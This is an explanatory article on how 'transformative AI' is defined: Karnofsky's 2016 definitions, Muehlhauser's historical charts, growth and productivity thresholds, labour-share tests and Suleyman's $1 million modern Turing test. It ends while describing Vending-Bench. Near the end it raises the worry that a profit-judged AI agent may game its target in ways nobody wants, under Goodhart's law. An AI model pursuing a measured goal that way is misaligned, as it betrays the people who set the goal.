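# Transformative AI: defining advanced AI by its effects on science and economic growth

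## What is transformative AI, and why was the term coined?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. The agricultural revolution turned hunter-gatherers into settled farmers. The industrial revolution, which began in Britain in the mid-18th century, moved production from hand labor to machines and factories, and average incomes have climbed ever since. Most accounts of how AI could have such an effect involve faster science and faster economic growth.

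The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effects, unlike the better-known term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which refers to an AI that could do the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. Such a system would be an AGI even if nobody used it.

Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in May 2016, writing for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). The organisation planned to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year and needed to say what kind of AI it had in mind.

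### The funder's question

Open Philanthropy chose causes by their importance, their neglect by other funders and the chance of making progress on them. It also practised "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few enormous successes, so it cared a good deal about how large a success could be. In US policy, its staff had looked for reforms that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set a higher standard and asked whether a development in a given field could compare with the most significant developments in history. He thought that AI, unlike most causes, might meet this standard, and that ignoring the possibility would be a mistake.

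The existing vocabulary was poorly suited to a grantmaker worried about AI's consequences. An earlier Open Philanthropy write-up, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had described the subject as systems that could do "many or even all of the cognitive tasks that humans perform". That wording compares AI with the human mind, which invites disputes the grantmaker doesn't need to settle, such as whether a machine really thinks, or could be conscious or have emotions. On Karnofsky's account, a transformative system might lack many human abilities, as long as it had enough ability to change the world.

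Forecasting gave him another reason to use the wider term. He believed that there were many paths to transformative AI and that some of them did not require copying most of what a brain does. This belief contributed to his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years.

### Two definitions

Karnofsky's rough definition covers any AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the farming or industrial revolutions. Since this leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which a system meets by fitting at least one of these descriptions:

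- AI systems that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, without human help, in developing some other technology, where that technology later gets wide credit as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the two revolutions.
- AI systems that could do, without human help and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or that earned over half of the world's wages.
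- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

The phrase "without human help" in the research test distinguishes transformative AI from the systems of 2016. It doesn't predict that scientists would disappear, and Karnofsky thought that people and machines together might well work faster than machines alone. The labour test uses the tasks that made up jobs in 2016 because people would presumably move to other work if machines took over most of those tasks. A test based on current jobs would therefore become harder to meet each time AI came close to meeting it.

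Although "transformative AI" names an effect, the labour test is the one part of Karnofsky's detailed definition that concerns only what AI could do and at what price. Someone could in principle check it before the economy had changed at all. The research test and the test for AI-centred technology can be settled only after a historical transition, once people agree on what drove it.

That mixture is part of why neither definition strictly implies the other, as Karnofsky acknowledged. Suppose an AI system could do most of the jobs of 2016, but for about the same money as the people who held them. Employers would gain little by switching, and laws or customers might keep the system out of many workplaces. The system would meet the detailed definition without causing a revolution. Karnofsky thought this unlikely, since a system with such broad abilities would probably far surpass people in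 some fields.

Suppose instead that AI made human physicists and engineers several times as productive but could not replace them, and they used the extra speed to develop extremely cheap, clean energy that transformed the economy. The rough definition would apply, because AI would have precipitated the transition. But the case would meet none of the detailed definition's tests, because the scientists were still necessary, the system could not do most jobs, and the technology that drove the change was an energy source that did not centrally involve AI. This is a gap in the detailed definition, since helping human researchers is an obvious way for AI to affect science.

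Karnofsky meant the term to be looser than AGI, superintelligence (an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest) and "high-level machine intelligence" (a system that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person). He thought anything that met one of those definitions would probably pass the labour test. A system could also pass the test without meeting any of them. For example, a system that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did, while being no use at most other work.

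However, the evidence of progress he cited was about ability, and much of it came from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. On the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Such results can support a forecast that transformative AI is coming, but they cannot establish that it has arrived, because a system may beat people on a test and have little effect outside it.

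### How large a change Karnofsky meant

Other writers soon took up the term and used it more loosely. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) collected four definitions from the preceding years. Allan Dafoe's definition required that AI could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but did not compare those changes to any historical event. Michael Horowitz's covered AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, so it depended on the AI's abilities and not on its effects on the world. Consultancies and the White House were already describing AI as transforming business and American life. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still preferred the term to AGI because it covers a broader range of systems that deserve concern, but they complained that even writers who kept the comparison with the industrial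 revolution had not explained what "comparable" would involve.

Open Philanthropy had run into the same problem. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, reported that most people who encountered Karnofsky's definition misunderstood it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, partly blamed talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". The confusion is understandable because Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, had popularised that phrase only months before Karnofsky's essay, in language at least as grand. Schwab (2016), in *The 4th Industrial Revolution*, promised a transformation "unlike anything humankind has experienced before". But a fourth industrial revolution belongs in a series with the second and third, the ages of electricity and of computers, and Muehlhauser's point was that those were far smaller changes than the first.

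His support for this came from an earlier personal project. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, charted six measures of human well-being and power from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE:

- life expectancy at birth
- economic output per person
- the share of people in extreme poverty
- the energy each person captures, as food, fuel and materials
- war-making capacity
- the share of people who live in a democracy

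Muehlhauser included war-making capacity in a list about well-being as a stand-in for technology in general. He reasoned that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can move people and goods just as fast.

All six lines are nearly flat for almost three thousand years and then bend sharply after 1800. Global life expectancy was probably between 25 and 30 years before the industrial revolution, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. Output per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800, then reached $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Major historical events barely affected these trends. Muehlhauser estimated that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population and the Second World War about 2.9%, but neither had a lasting effect on the lines.

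Another of his comparisons perhaps illustrates the threshold best. A universal cure for cancer would add about 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, and less on average elsewhere. That is about a thirteenth of the 36 years gained since the industrial revolution. An AI system that cured every cancer and did nothing else would be one of the great achievements of medicine, but it would fall well short of being transformative in this sense.

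The charts have weaknesses, most of which Muehlhauser pointed out himself. They leave out happiness and social trust, which people care about a great deal, because he found no usable long-run data on either. The series for energy and war-making cover only the leading regions of East and West. He also assumed that the industrial revolution caused the bend, and called that assumption "quite plausibly wrong". This last doubt matters little for defining transformative AI, because the charts matter there for the size of the change, which is the same whatever the cause.

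When people call AI transformative, they usually have in mind what economists call a general-purpose technology: one that spreads across most sectors and prompts further inventions, as the steam engine, electricity and the computer did. AI could be a general-purpose technology and still not meet Karnofsky's threshold for transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone noted that electricity remade daily life but did not, alone, change the measures of human welfare as drastically as the industrial revolution had. They borrowed the economic historian Joel Mokyr's description of the industrial revolution as a "phase transition", after which the old parameters of the system stop applying. In a companion essay also titled *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky named some developments that might matter a great deal without qualifying as transformative, including widespread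 self-driving cars and ordinary automation.

The term "transformative" covers harmful changes as well as beneficial ones. The agricultural revolution is one of the two events Karnofsky uses as a benchmark, and he later guessed on his blog Cold Takes that the quality of life fell noticeably when farming arrived. Muehlhauser was also willing to count a disaster as transformative if it was large enough to return human welfare to its pre-industrial level. Karnofsky expected the consequences of AI to be good on the whole, but a technology this powerful could also do global damage through misuse or accident, and that prospect had drawn a funder to the subject.

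### Growth before and after the industrial revolution

Economic output has become the usual measure, of Muehlhauser's six, for discussing transformative AI. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services an economy produces in a year. "Final" means that the flour in a loaf counts only once, as part of the bread. Bolt and van Zanden explain in a chapter for the OECD that statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up everyone's income, all spending on final goods, or the value each industry contributes.

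The growth rate is the percentage by which GDP rises in a year, adjusted for inflation. Small differences in growth rates compound, and they are easier to see in the time an economy takes to double. That time in years is about 70 divided by the growth rate, so an economy doubles in about 35 years at 2% growth and 7 years at 10%.

The growth rates below are the standard long-run estimates from the economic historian Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). The doubling times follow from his estimates of world GDP.

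| Period | Growth of world GDP (% a year) | Growth of GDP per person (% a year) | Years for world GDP to double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–1000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | over 5,000 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 460 |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 215 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 74 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11 | 1.30 | 33 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82 | 0.88 | 38 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90 | 2.92 | 14 |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05 | 1.41 | 23 |

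The world economy's growth rate rose more than sixfold between the last pre-industrial centuries and the decades before the First World War. From 1500 to 1820, the economy grew mostly because there were more people, while output per person barely changed. After 1870, most growth came from each person producing more.

Output per person can rise because workers get more machines, or because the same workers and machines produce more. Economists track the second with total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital. If labour and capital both grow by 2% a year and output grows by 3%, TFP is growing by about 1%. Much of new technology's effect on output comes through TFP, which is how AI that speeds up science could change the growth rate.

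Estimates for the year 1000 are not very reliable, and Maddison warned that his figures before 1820 relied more on conjecture. Historians have since rebuilt many national series from better evidence. Broadberry and Fukao, in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*, used that work and found less steady growth. They estimate that world output per person grew by 0.06% a year from 1500 to 1700, shrank during the 18th century as incomes in China and India fell, and then grew by 0.33% a year from 1800 to 1870. That last rate is lower than Maddison's for the early industrial decades, but still well above the earlier rates. *The Maddison Project* (2024), from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, likewise found that some places grew earlier but that the world economy did not accelerate until after 1820. It estimates that output per person rose by 1,271% from 1820 to 2020.

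That is nearly a fourteenfold increase, but only about 1.3% a year. Broadberry and Fukao estimate that output per person grew just 0.8% a year between 1800 and 1870 even in north-western Europe, where industrialisation began. The industrial revolution was enormous because modest growth continued for two centuries. "Comparable to the industrial revolution" could therefore mean a similar total gain, a similar jump in the growth rate or something much faster, and later authors have set numerical thresholds to specify which they mean.

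Muehlhauser thought the full impact of transformative AI had a decent chance of becoming more or less "locked in" within a few decades, though he did not expect it to arrive by then. The eventual impact of the industrial revolution may likewise have been all but certain by 1810, yet a statistician that year with perfect data on the world economy would have found little out of the ordinary. Growth stayed below 1% a year for another two generations. If AI followed the same course, the developments that made the transition inevitable would come well before anyone could use growth figures to prove that it had begun.

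## How much change counts as transformative?

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to make the comparison with the industrial revolution less vague by dividing transformative AI into three levels. Every level requires a change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that even a highly motivated group could not undo it. Electricity changed life irreversibly because so much now depends on it that removing it would disrupt health care and trade badly enough to kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons changed life irreversibly by altering incentives, since every great power must now consider them before fighting another.

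The levels differ in breadth, which is how many aspects of life the change affects, and in extremity, which is how large the change is for its period:

- Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. The precedent is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- Transformative AI could irreversibly change most important aspects of life. The precedents are electricity and the internal combustion engine, and one sign of such a change would be higher productivity across the whole economy.
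- Radically transformative AI could do all this and also shift the measures of human well-being as drastically as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI that reversed social trends people had thought permanent would count too.

Karnofsky's meaning of "transformative" matches only what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call "radically transformative". They use "transformative" alone for a change about as large as the one electricity brought, which is the meaning Muehlhauser had tried to rule out.

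The gap between those two meanings is large. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could add 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Growth rose by roughly the same amount after the electric motor and the personal computer, which the paper calls transformative technologies. US labour productivity normally grows by about 1.4% a year, so the boost would cut its doubling time from about 50 years to 24. But even at the faster rate, productivity would take about 90 years to rise fourteenfold, as world output per person has since 1820.

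The three levels depend on what an AI technology has the potential to do, so they are not based purely on its effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose this wording because nobody can be certain in advance how much change a system will cause. They thought the AI of their day could already be narrowly transformative if governments used it widely for surveillance, and that this would depend more on politics than on technology. The wording has a drawback for forecasters, however, because a system can qualify and then never change anything.

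There is also no minimum size for a narrow transformation. One of the paper's examples of a technology that society cannot easily abandon is the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878 and is probably not the best arrangement of keys. Few people would consider it as transformative as nuclear weapons. At the other end of the scale, no single invention clearly caused the industrial revolution, so radically transformative AI has no exact precedent. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggested that AI might still be radically transformative because it is a method that produces a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robots that learn.

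They left open whether smaller transformations would come before a radical one. Steam power spread from one use to many, whereas nuclear weapons changed warfare without leading directly to anything broader. If radical change came without smaller changes first, governments would have less warning. Speed also matters for smaller changes, because AI might have an effect as large as electricity's in much less time, leaving employers less time to find new uses for displaced workers. One reason to use a growth rate as the threshold is that it distinguishes a fast change from a slow one of the same size, which the three levels do not.

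### A threshold in productivity growth

According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the working paper *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) to a sustained rate of at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. The paper lists several ways this could happen: AI might bring radically new products or production methods, make cognitive labour much more abundant, or create new kinds of economic organisation.

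TFP is abstract, so it helps to convert the threshold into growth in output per worker. The converted figure is higher because people invest part of any extra output in new machines, which raise output again. The size of this effect depends on the share of income that goes to owners of capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts labour's share at 60%, which leaves 40% for capital. With that split, a 1% increase in machines per worker raises output per worker by about 0.4%.

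In the long run, machines per worker grow as fast as output per worker. This gives a simple equation:

growth in output per worker = TFP growth + 0.4 × growth in output per worker

Growth in output per worker is therefore TFP growth divided by 0.6. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) derive the same relation in a more general form, dividing TFP growth by one minus capital's share. If TFP normally grows by 1% a year, output per worker grows by about 1.7%. Tripling TFP growth raises that to 5%, and a fivefold increase raises it to about 8%.

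These results depend heavily on the historical average used. If the normal rate of TFP growth were 0.5%, the threshold would be only about 2.5% to 4% growth in output per worker, and the bottom of that range is close to what rich countries have already experienced. If the normal rate were 1.5%, the threshold would be 7.5% to 12.5%. AI could also change labour's share. In the most extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues consider, the share falls to 45% by 2030. If it stayed there, TFP growth of 3% to 5% would mean long-run growth of about 7% to 11% in output per worker.

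Some countries have grown by 5% to 8% a year for decades while catching up with richer ones, mostly by adopting technology that already existed. A country at the technological frontier would have to invent new technology to grow as fast. In Maddison's estimates, world output per person grew fastest between 1950 and 1973, at 2.92% a year.

The same three economists, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, have described transformative AI in other ways for other purposes. In September 2025 they ran a conference at Stanford for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, and told speakers to assume that the technology already existed. One description they offered was a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* explains this as millions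 of systems that equal or surpass the world's best minds in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any person.

That definition is based on the AI's abilities, and the conference probably needed one of that kind. Economists can't usefully study whether transformative AI would raise productivity growth if the term already means AI that multiplies productivity growth.

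In July 2026 the three also helped organise a public statement on AI and the economy, which warned of a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (Forbes, 2026). Karnofsky's definition requires only a change of equal size and sets no time limit. Growth at the productivity threshold could meet that definition, but only if it lasted. Ten years of growth at 5% to 8% would raise output per worker by roughly 60% to 120%, while matching the fourteenfold increase since 1820 would take between 34 and 54 years at those rates.

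### Growth of 30% a year

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a much higher figure in a 2021 report on whether advanced AI could cause explosive growth. He counted growth as explosive if world output rose by at least 30% a year, about ten times the average rate of the industrial age. He was defining explosive growth rather than transformative AI, so one could accept his definition and still believe that AI would be transformative at growth rates well below 30%. The figure has nevertheless become a marker for transformative AI. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), an early draft of a research agenda by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, lists it among the proposed benchmarks.

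These rates are easier to compare as lengths of time. The 5% and 8% rates below are for output per worker, while the 15% and 30% rates are for total output and so include any growth in the workforce. Workforce growth makes little difference at such high rates.

| Growth a year | Where the figure comes from | Years to double | Years to grow fourteenfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Roughly the long-run rate in developed countries | 35 | 133 |
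| 5% | TFP growth at 3 times a normal 1% | 14 | 54 |
| 8% | TFP growth at 5 times a normal 1% | 9 | 34 |
| 15% | Growth in 2030 in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues | 5 | 19 |
| 30% | Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 2.6 | 10 |

(Dividing 70 by the growth rate works well for small rates but gives 2.3 years at 30%, which is a little too short.)

At 30% growth a year, the economy would more than double in the three years a company might spend building a factory. In ten years, total output would grow by about the same factor as world output per person did in the two centuries after 1820. Growth during the industrial revolution was much slower. An AI-driven economy could therefore fall far short of Davidson's threshold and still change as much as the economy did in the industrial revolution, at several times the speed.

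"Transformative" could instead mean a similar jump in the growth rate, which rose more than sixfold as the world industrialised. The same jump from the recent rate of about 3% would bring growth to about 20% a year, well above the productivity threshold and well below Davidson's. Karnofsky's phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution" does not specify which of these three thresholds applies.

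Korinek and colleagues consider scenarios of very different sizes under the heading of transformative AI. US GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI in their "modest" scenario, and 8.3% higher in their "substantial" one. They match the substantial scenario to forecasts such as Goldman Sachs's, which predicts a boost of 1.5 percentage points a year. The electric motor was followed by a boost of the same size, so Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone might well call this scenario transformative. But Korinek and colleagues reserve "transformative effects" for their "extreme" scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year.

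Even in the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is only 32% higher than it would have been without AI. A growth rate can reach transformative levels well before living standards do, because gains take time to build up. If growth then fell back to normal, the whole episode would have less than doubled output. A growth threshold therefore needs to specify a duration as well as a rate.

### Definitions by share of work

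Other definitions measure how much human work AI could do. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) sets the highest possible requirement, that unaided machines be able to do every economically valuable task better than people, and so automate all human labour "if implemented". The phrase "if implemented" makes this a capability-based definition, so the AI would still qualify if a country banned the machines or did not buy them.

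Growiec and Prettner nonetheless quote Karnofsky's wording as though it expressed the same idea. AI can meet either definition without meeting the other. For example, AI that did 70% of all work might cause a new industrial revolution and so meet Karnofsky's definition, but it would not meet theirs, which requires AI to do every task. They consider their definition somewhat harder to meet than AGI because it requires wide economic usefulness as well as intellectual ability. They expect growth to rise towards 20% to 30% a year after full automation, since computing hardware has historically improved at that pace.

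Trammell and Korinek call AI transformative when it makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself. Today, adding machines eventually leaves too few people to operate them. If machines could also do the people's work, building more of them would keep raising output even if the workforce stayed the same size.

Whether AI meets this definition depends partly on wages. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots can already do all human work, but nobody builds them because people cost less. Other technology gradually makes workers more productive and raises their pay until robots become cheaper. The robots then become transformative without having improved, so a test of their technical abilities would have had the same result at the beginning and the end.

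This definition can also conflict with the productivity threshold, even though Korinek helped write both. If TFP grows by 1% a year and capital receives 33% of income, the long-run formula gives output growth of about 1.5% a year. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which full automation raises capital's share to 95%, with the remaining 5% going to land and other natural resources. The formula then gives output growth of 20% a year, although TFP still grows by 1%.

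An economy growing by 20% a year would double in under four years, yet it would not meet a requirement for TFP growth of 3% to 5%, largely because of how the growth is counted. Most of the extra output comes from an enormous number of new robots and computers, which statisticians count as capital, so it does not show up in TFP. The threshold would work better if AI also sped up invention, because the same inputs would then produce more. Anyone using TFP to watch for transformative AI should probably also watch output and capital's share of income.

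Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has suggested a less demanding test based on ordinary hiring. He calls it an "economic Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should try to pass for a person in conversation. Mann discussed the test in a July 2025 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, which introduced it as a way to know when AGI has arrived. He prefers the term "transformative AI", according to *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI*, a set of notes on the interview.

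In another listener's notes, *Lenny's Podcast*, an AI passes for a particular job if a company would hire it on a three-month contract without knowing that it was a machine. Transformative AI arrives when AI passes for 50% of jobs, weighted by pay, and the notes mention economic growth above 10% a year as a possible result. The test is still capability-based, because the company only has to be willing to hire the AI. But competence is harder to fake on a long contract than on a short exam, since the employer sees months of work.

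Weighting by pay can make a big difference. If two of ten workers earn $200,000 each and the other eight earn $50,000 each, the top two receive half of the total pay. An AI that could replace only those two would meet Mann's threshold, even though it couldn't do the other eight jobs. The weighting makes sense for measuring economic value but is less useful for estimating how many people might lose their jobs.

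Automating half of all work would also do much less for growth than automating all of it. Suppose people divide their time equally between two kinds of work, and every product needs both in fixed proportions. If machines took over one kind and everyone moved to the other, output could double. If the doubling took seven years, output would grow by about 10% a year during that time, and then the supply of people would limit growth again. For comparison, output per person has doubled almost four times since 1820. The gain would be larger if businesses could easily substitute automated work for the rest.

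Tests of this kind also need a reference date. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla has proposed a threshold of 80% of human tasks in 80% of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues object that the share of tasks AI can do depends on which tasks people are doing at the time. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what people did in 1800, so by the standards of that year they met the threshold long ago without AI. Karnofsky's labour test avoids the problem because it is tied to a specific year, 2016.

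### The definitions side by side

| Source | What it measures | Threshold | Effect or capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky's rough definition | Historical change | Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger | Effect |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrowly transformative | Irreversible change in one domain | Comparable to nuclear weapons in warfare | Potential effect |
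| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, transformative | Irreversible change across society | Comparable to electricity | Potential effect |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radically transformative | Irreversible change in human well-being or major social trends | Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Potential effect |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | TFP growth | Sustained at 3 to 5 times the historical average or more | Effect |
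| Davidson, explosive growth | Growth in world output | At least 30% a year | Effect |
| Trammell and Korinek | How well capital can replace labour | Well enough for capital to drive growth alone | Capability, taking cost into account |
| Growiec and Prettner | Economically valuable tasks | All of them, done better than people do them | Capability |
| Agrawal and colleagues, conference description | Cognitive ability and speed | Millions of systems at or above the level of the best human minds | Capability |
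| Mann | Jobs weighted by pay | AI could win a three-month contract for 50% | Capability |
| Khosla | Human tasks | 80% of tasks in 80% of jobs | Capability |

Researchers can work with this variety as long as they say which definition they are using, but it causes more trouble in law. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review covering 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, notes that courts in many countries read legal terms according to their ordinary meaning. The ordinary meaning of "transformative" is broad. If a legislature wrote a law about transformative AI with a new industrial revolution in mind, a court might apply it to software that had only changed how an industry worked.

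A numerical threshold reduces that risk but can go out of date. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", which it first defined as machines capable of 195 million theoretical operations a second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to revise the number six times within a decade. A threshold of 30% growth would not go out of date in that way, but a government could only confirm that the economy had crossed it after the change was well under way.

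## What did Suleyman and Bhaskar propose in 2023?

Growth figures would confirm an economic transformation late, so a test that an AI could pass or fail beforehand would help. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman and the writer Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI given $100,000 could make $1 million by selling things online. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, a leading AI company, in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's AI division.

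### Two technologies at once

The test comes from *The Coming Wave*, in which Suleyman and Bhaskar describe history as a series of waves. In each wave, a general-purpose technology appears, gets cheaper and easier to use, and spreads almost everywhere. They think the next wave will centre on AI and synthetic biology (designing new organisms or redesigning existing ones). They expect the ability to engineer both intelligence and life to leave little unchanged, because nearly everything people use comes from human intelligence or from living things.

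They also expect progress in one field to speed up the others. In an October interview at The Economic Club of New York (2023), Suleyman called intelligence "a meta technology" because it can improve every other technology. One example was AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Suleyman said the real breakthrough would be predicting what each protein does, which would let researchers design far better drugs. But researchers had too little laboratory data linking shape to function, and he guessed that predicting function would take more than five years and perhaps ten. In this example, faster science depends on experiments as well as better AI.

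The Coming Wave makes large but vague economic claims. In the first chapter, Suleyman and Bhaskar promise "wealth and surplus unlike anything ever seen", along with new industries, medical advances and clean energy. Suleyman told the Economic Club that "radical abundance" would arrive within 30 years. According to the book's website, the next decade will be "the most productive in history". None of these claims comes with a growth rate. Ordinary growth would be enough to make the last one true if it refers to total output, because the world economy produces more in almost every decade than in the one before. Record growth in output per person would be much harder to achieve, because it would have to beat the boom of 1950 to 1973.

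*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticises the reasoning behind such predictions. It argues that Suleyman treats the exponential growth of computer hardware as part of a general pattern of exponential technological growth, then assumes the pattern will continue indefinitely. The objection seems fair, because faster chips are not evidence that drugs or power stations will improve at the same pace. The historical examples in Suleyman and Bhaskar's book, from pickaxes to phones, are also all technologies that caught on.

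Suleyman and Bhaskar coined the term "artificial capable intelligence" (ACI) for AI that can carry out complex real-world goals with little human oversight. Karnofsky had introduced the term "transformative AI" seven years before their book. The book's glossary has no entry for that term and uses "transformative" as an ordinary adjective, for applications of both AI and synthetic biology.

The glossary places ACI between the AI of 2023 and AGI. It also defines AGI unusually strictly, as AI that outperforms the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

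### The modern Turing test

Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, explained how the test would work:

1. Someone gives the AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. (In the book's version, the platform is Amazon.)
2. The AI researches what people might buy and designs a product.
3. It finds manufacturers and shippers and negotiates contracts with them.
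4. It creates a marketing campaign and runs it.
5. A human approves some of the decisions, opens a bank account and signs the contracts. The AI does the rest of the work.

In Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is a person or a machine. Suleyman thought the chatbots of 2023 were about to pass this test and arguably already had, but passing it revealed little about what they could accomplish or how they would affect society. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* credits a chatbot called Eugene Goostman with passing as early as 2014, but if it did pass, this had little effect on the economy.

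Suleyman objected that AGI was speculative and might be far off. He thought public debate focused on either the AI people already used or a distant superintelligence, and missed a stage in between that would matter sooner. If an AI passed the new test, that would be a warning that this stage had begun.

In July 2023 Suleyman wrote that an AI capable of passing the test could be "as little as two years away", although developers still had to make AI's memory more reliable and improve its ability to break large goals into smaller ones. He also wanted a public conversation, and probably a pause, before anyone released such a system. In a summary of their book for the Next Big Idea Club, Bhaskar and Suleyman gave a wider range for ACI of two to five years, or 2028 at the latest.

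The proposal doesn't specify how much the human may do. The summary describes an AI that makes the money "on its own", while in Suleyman's essay a person may approve "various points". Approval can involve a lot of judgment. If the AI suggests ten products and a person rejects nine, the person has chosen the product, which is one of the most important decisions in the business.

"Make $1 million" could also refer to either profit or sales. A shop that sold $1 million of goods at a 10% margin would make only $100,000 in profit. Fortune describes the task as turning the $100,000 into $1 million, which implies a profit of $900,000 and is probably what Suleyman meant.

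A larger problem is that an AI could pass the test by luck. Suppose an AI puts all its money into a product that has a one-in-ten chance of returning ten times the investment and will otherwise lose everything. If 100 copies of the AI each try this with a different product, about ten will finish with $1 million and pass the test, even though the 100 copies together would have made no profit. A useful version of the test would therefore need repeated attempts and a minimum success rate.

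An AI could also fail the test and still be good enough to run an ordinary business, because few human shopkeepers could multiply their money by ten in a few months.

### From one agent to the whole economy

Suleyman believed that passing the test would be a "seismic moment for the world economy". He reasoned that most of global GDP passes through screens in some way, and that a wide range of business tasks require only a computer. An AI that could design, source and market a product could presumably do much of this other work too. It would then do the work itself, and companies would need only a small team of human managers to oversee it.

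In the argument, the $1 million is evidence of ability, so the test is only partly based on effects. One agent (an AI system that takes actions to pursue a goal) must achieve something real, but the effect on the economy is only inferred, whereas the economists' threshold for productivity growth requires the economy itself to change.

Even 10,000 agents that each made $1 million in a year would earn only $10 billion, or about 0.03% of US GDP, which is now more than $30 trillion a year. Adding 1% to GDP would take more than 300,000 such agents, and all of their earnings would have to be new output.

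Much of the profit might come from other sellers rather than from new value. Suppose an agent sells phone cases to people who would otherwise have bought similar ones from another shop. Customers end up with the same number of phone cases, and the agent's gain is mostly the other shop's loss. The economy would benefit if the agent ran its shop with less labour and the displaced workers found something else to do, or if it invented a better product. The test does not distinguish profit that benefits the economy from profit taken from other shops. It would also be harder for many agents to pass at once, because they would compete for the same customers.

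Profit can understate an AI's value too. An AI that discovered a cheap way to store electricity, and whose owner gave the design away, might transform the economy without earning anything. Much of the book's case for abundance rests on this kind of scientific progress, but the test measures only retail. (The Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects, covers a wider range of work.)

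### Simulated shops and the pursuit of profit

Another criticism is that an agent judged only on profit may pursue it in ways nobody wants. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Results from simulated businesses suggest this worry is justified.

The best-known simulation is Vending-Bench, from the AI safety company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's average year-end bank balance over five runs.

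According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent begins with $500, pays $2 a day and goes bankrupt if it misses ten payments. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages, far more text than the model can take in at once, so the agent has to keep notes. The simulation therefore tests memory and long-range planning, two of the abilities that Suleyman considered missing in 2023.

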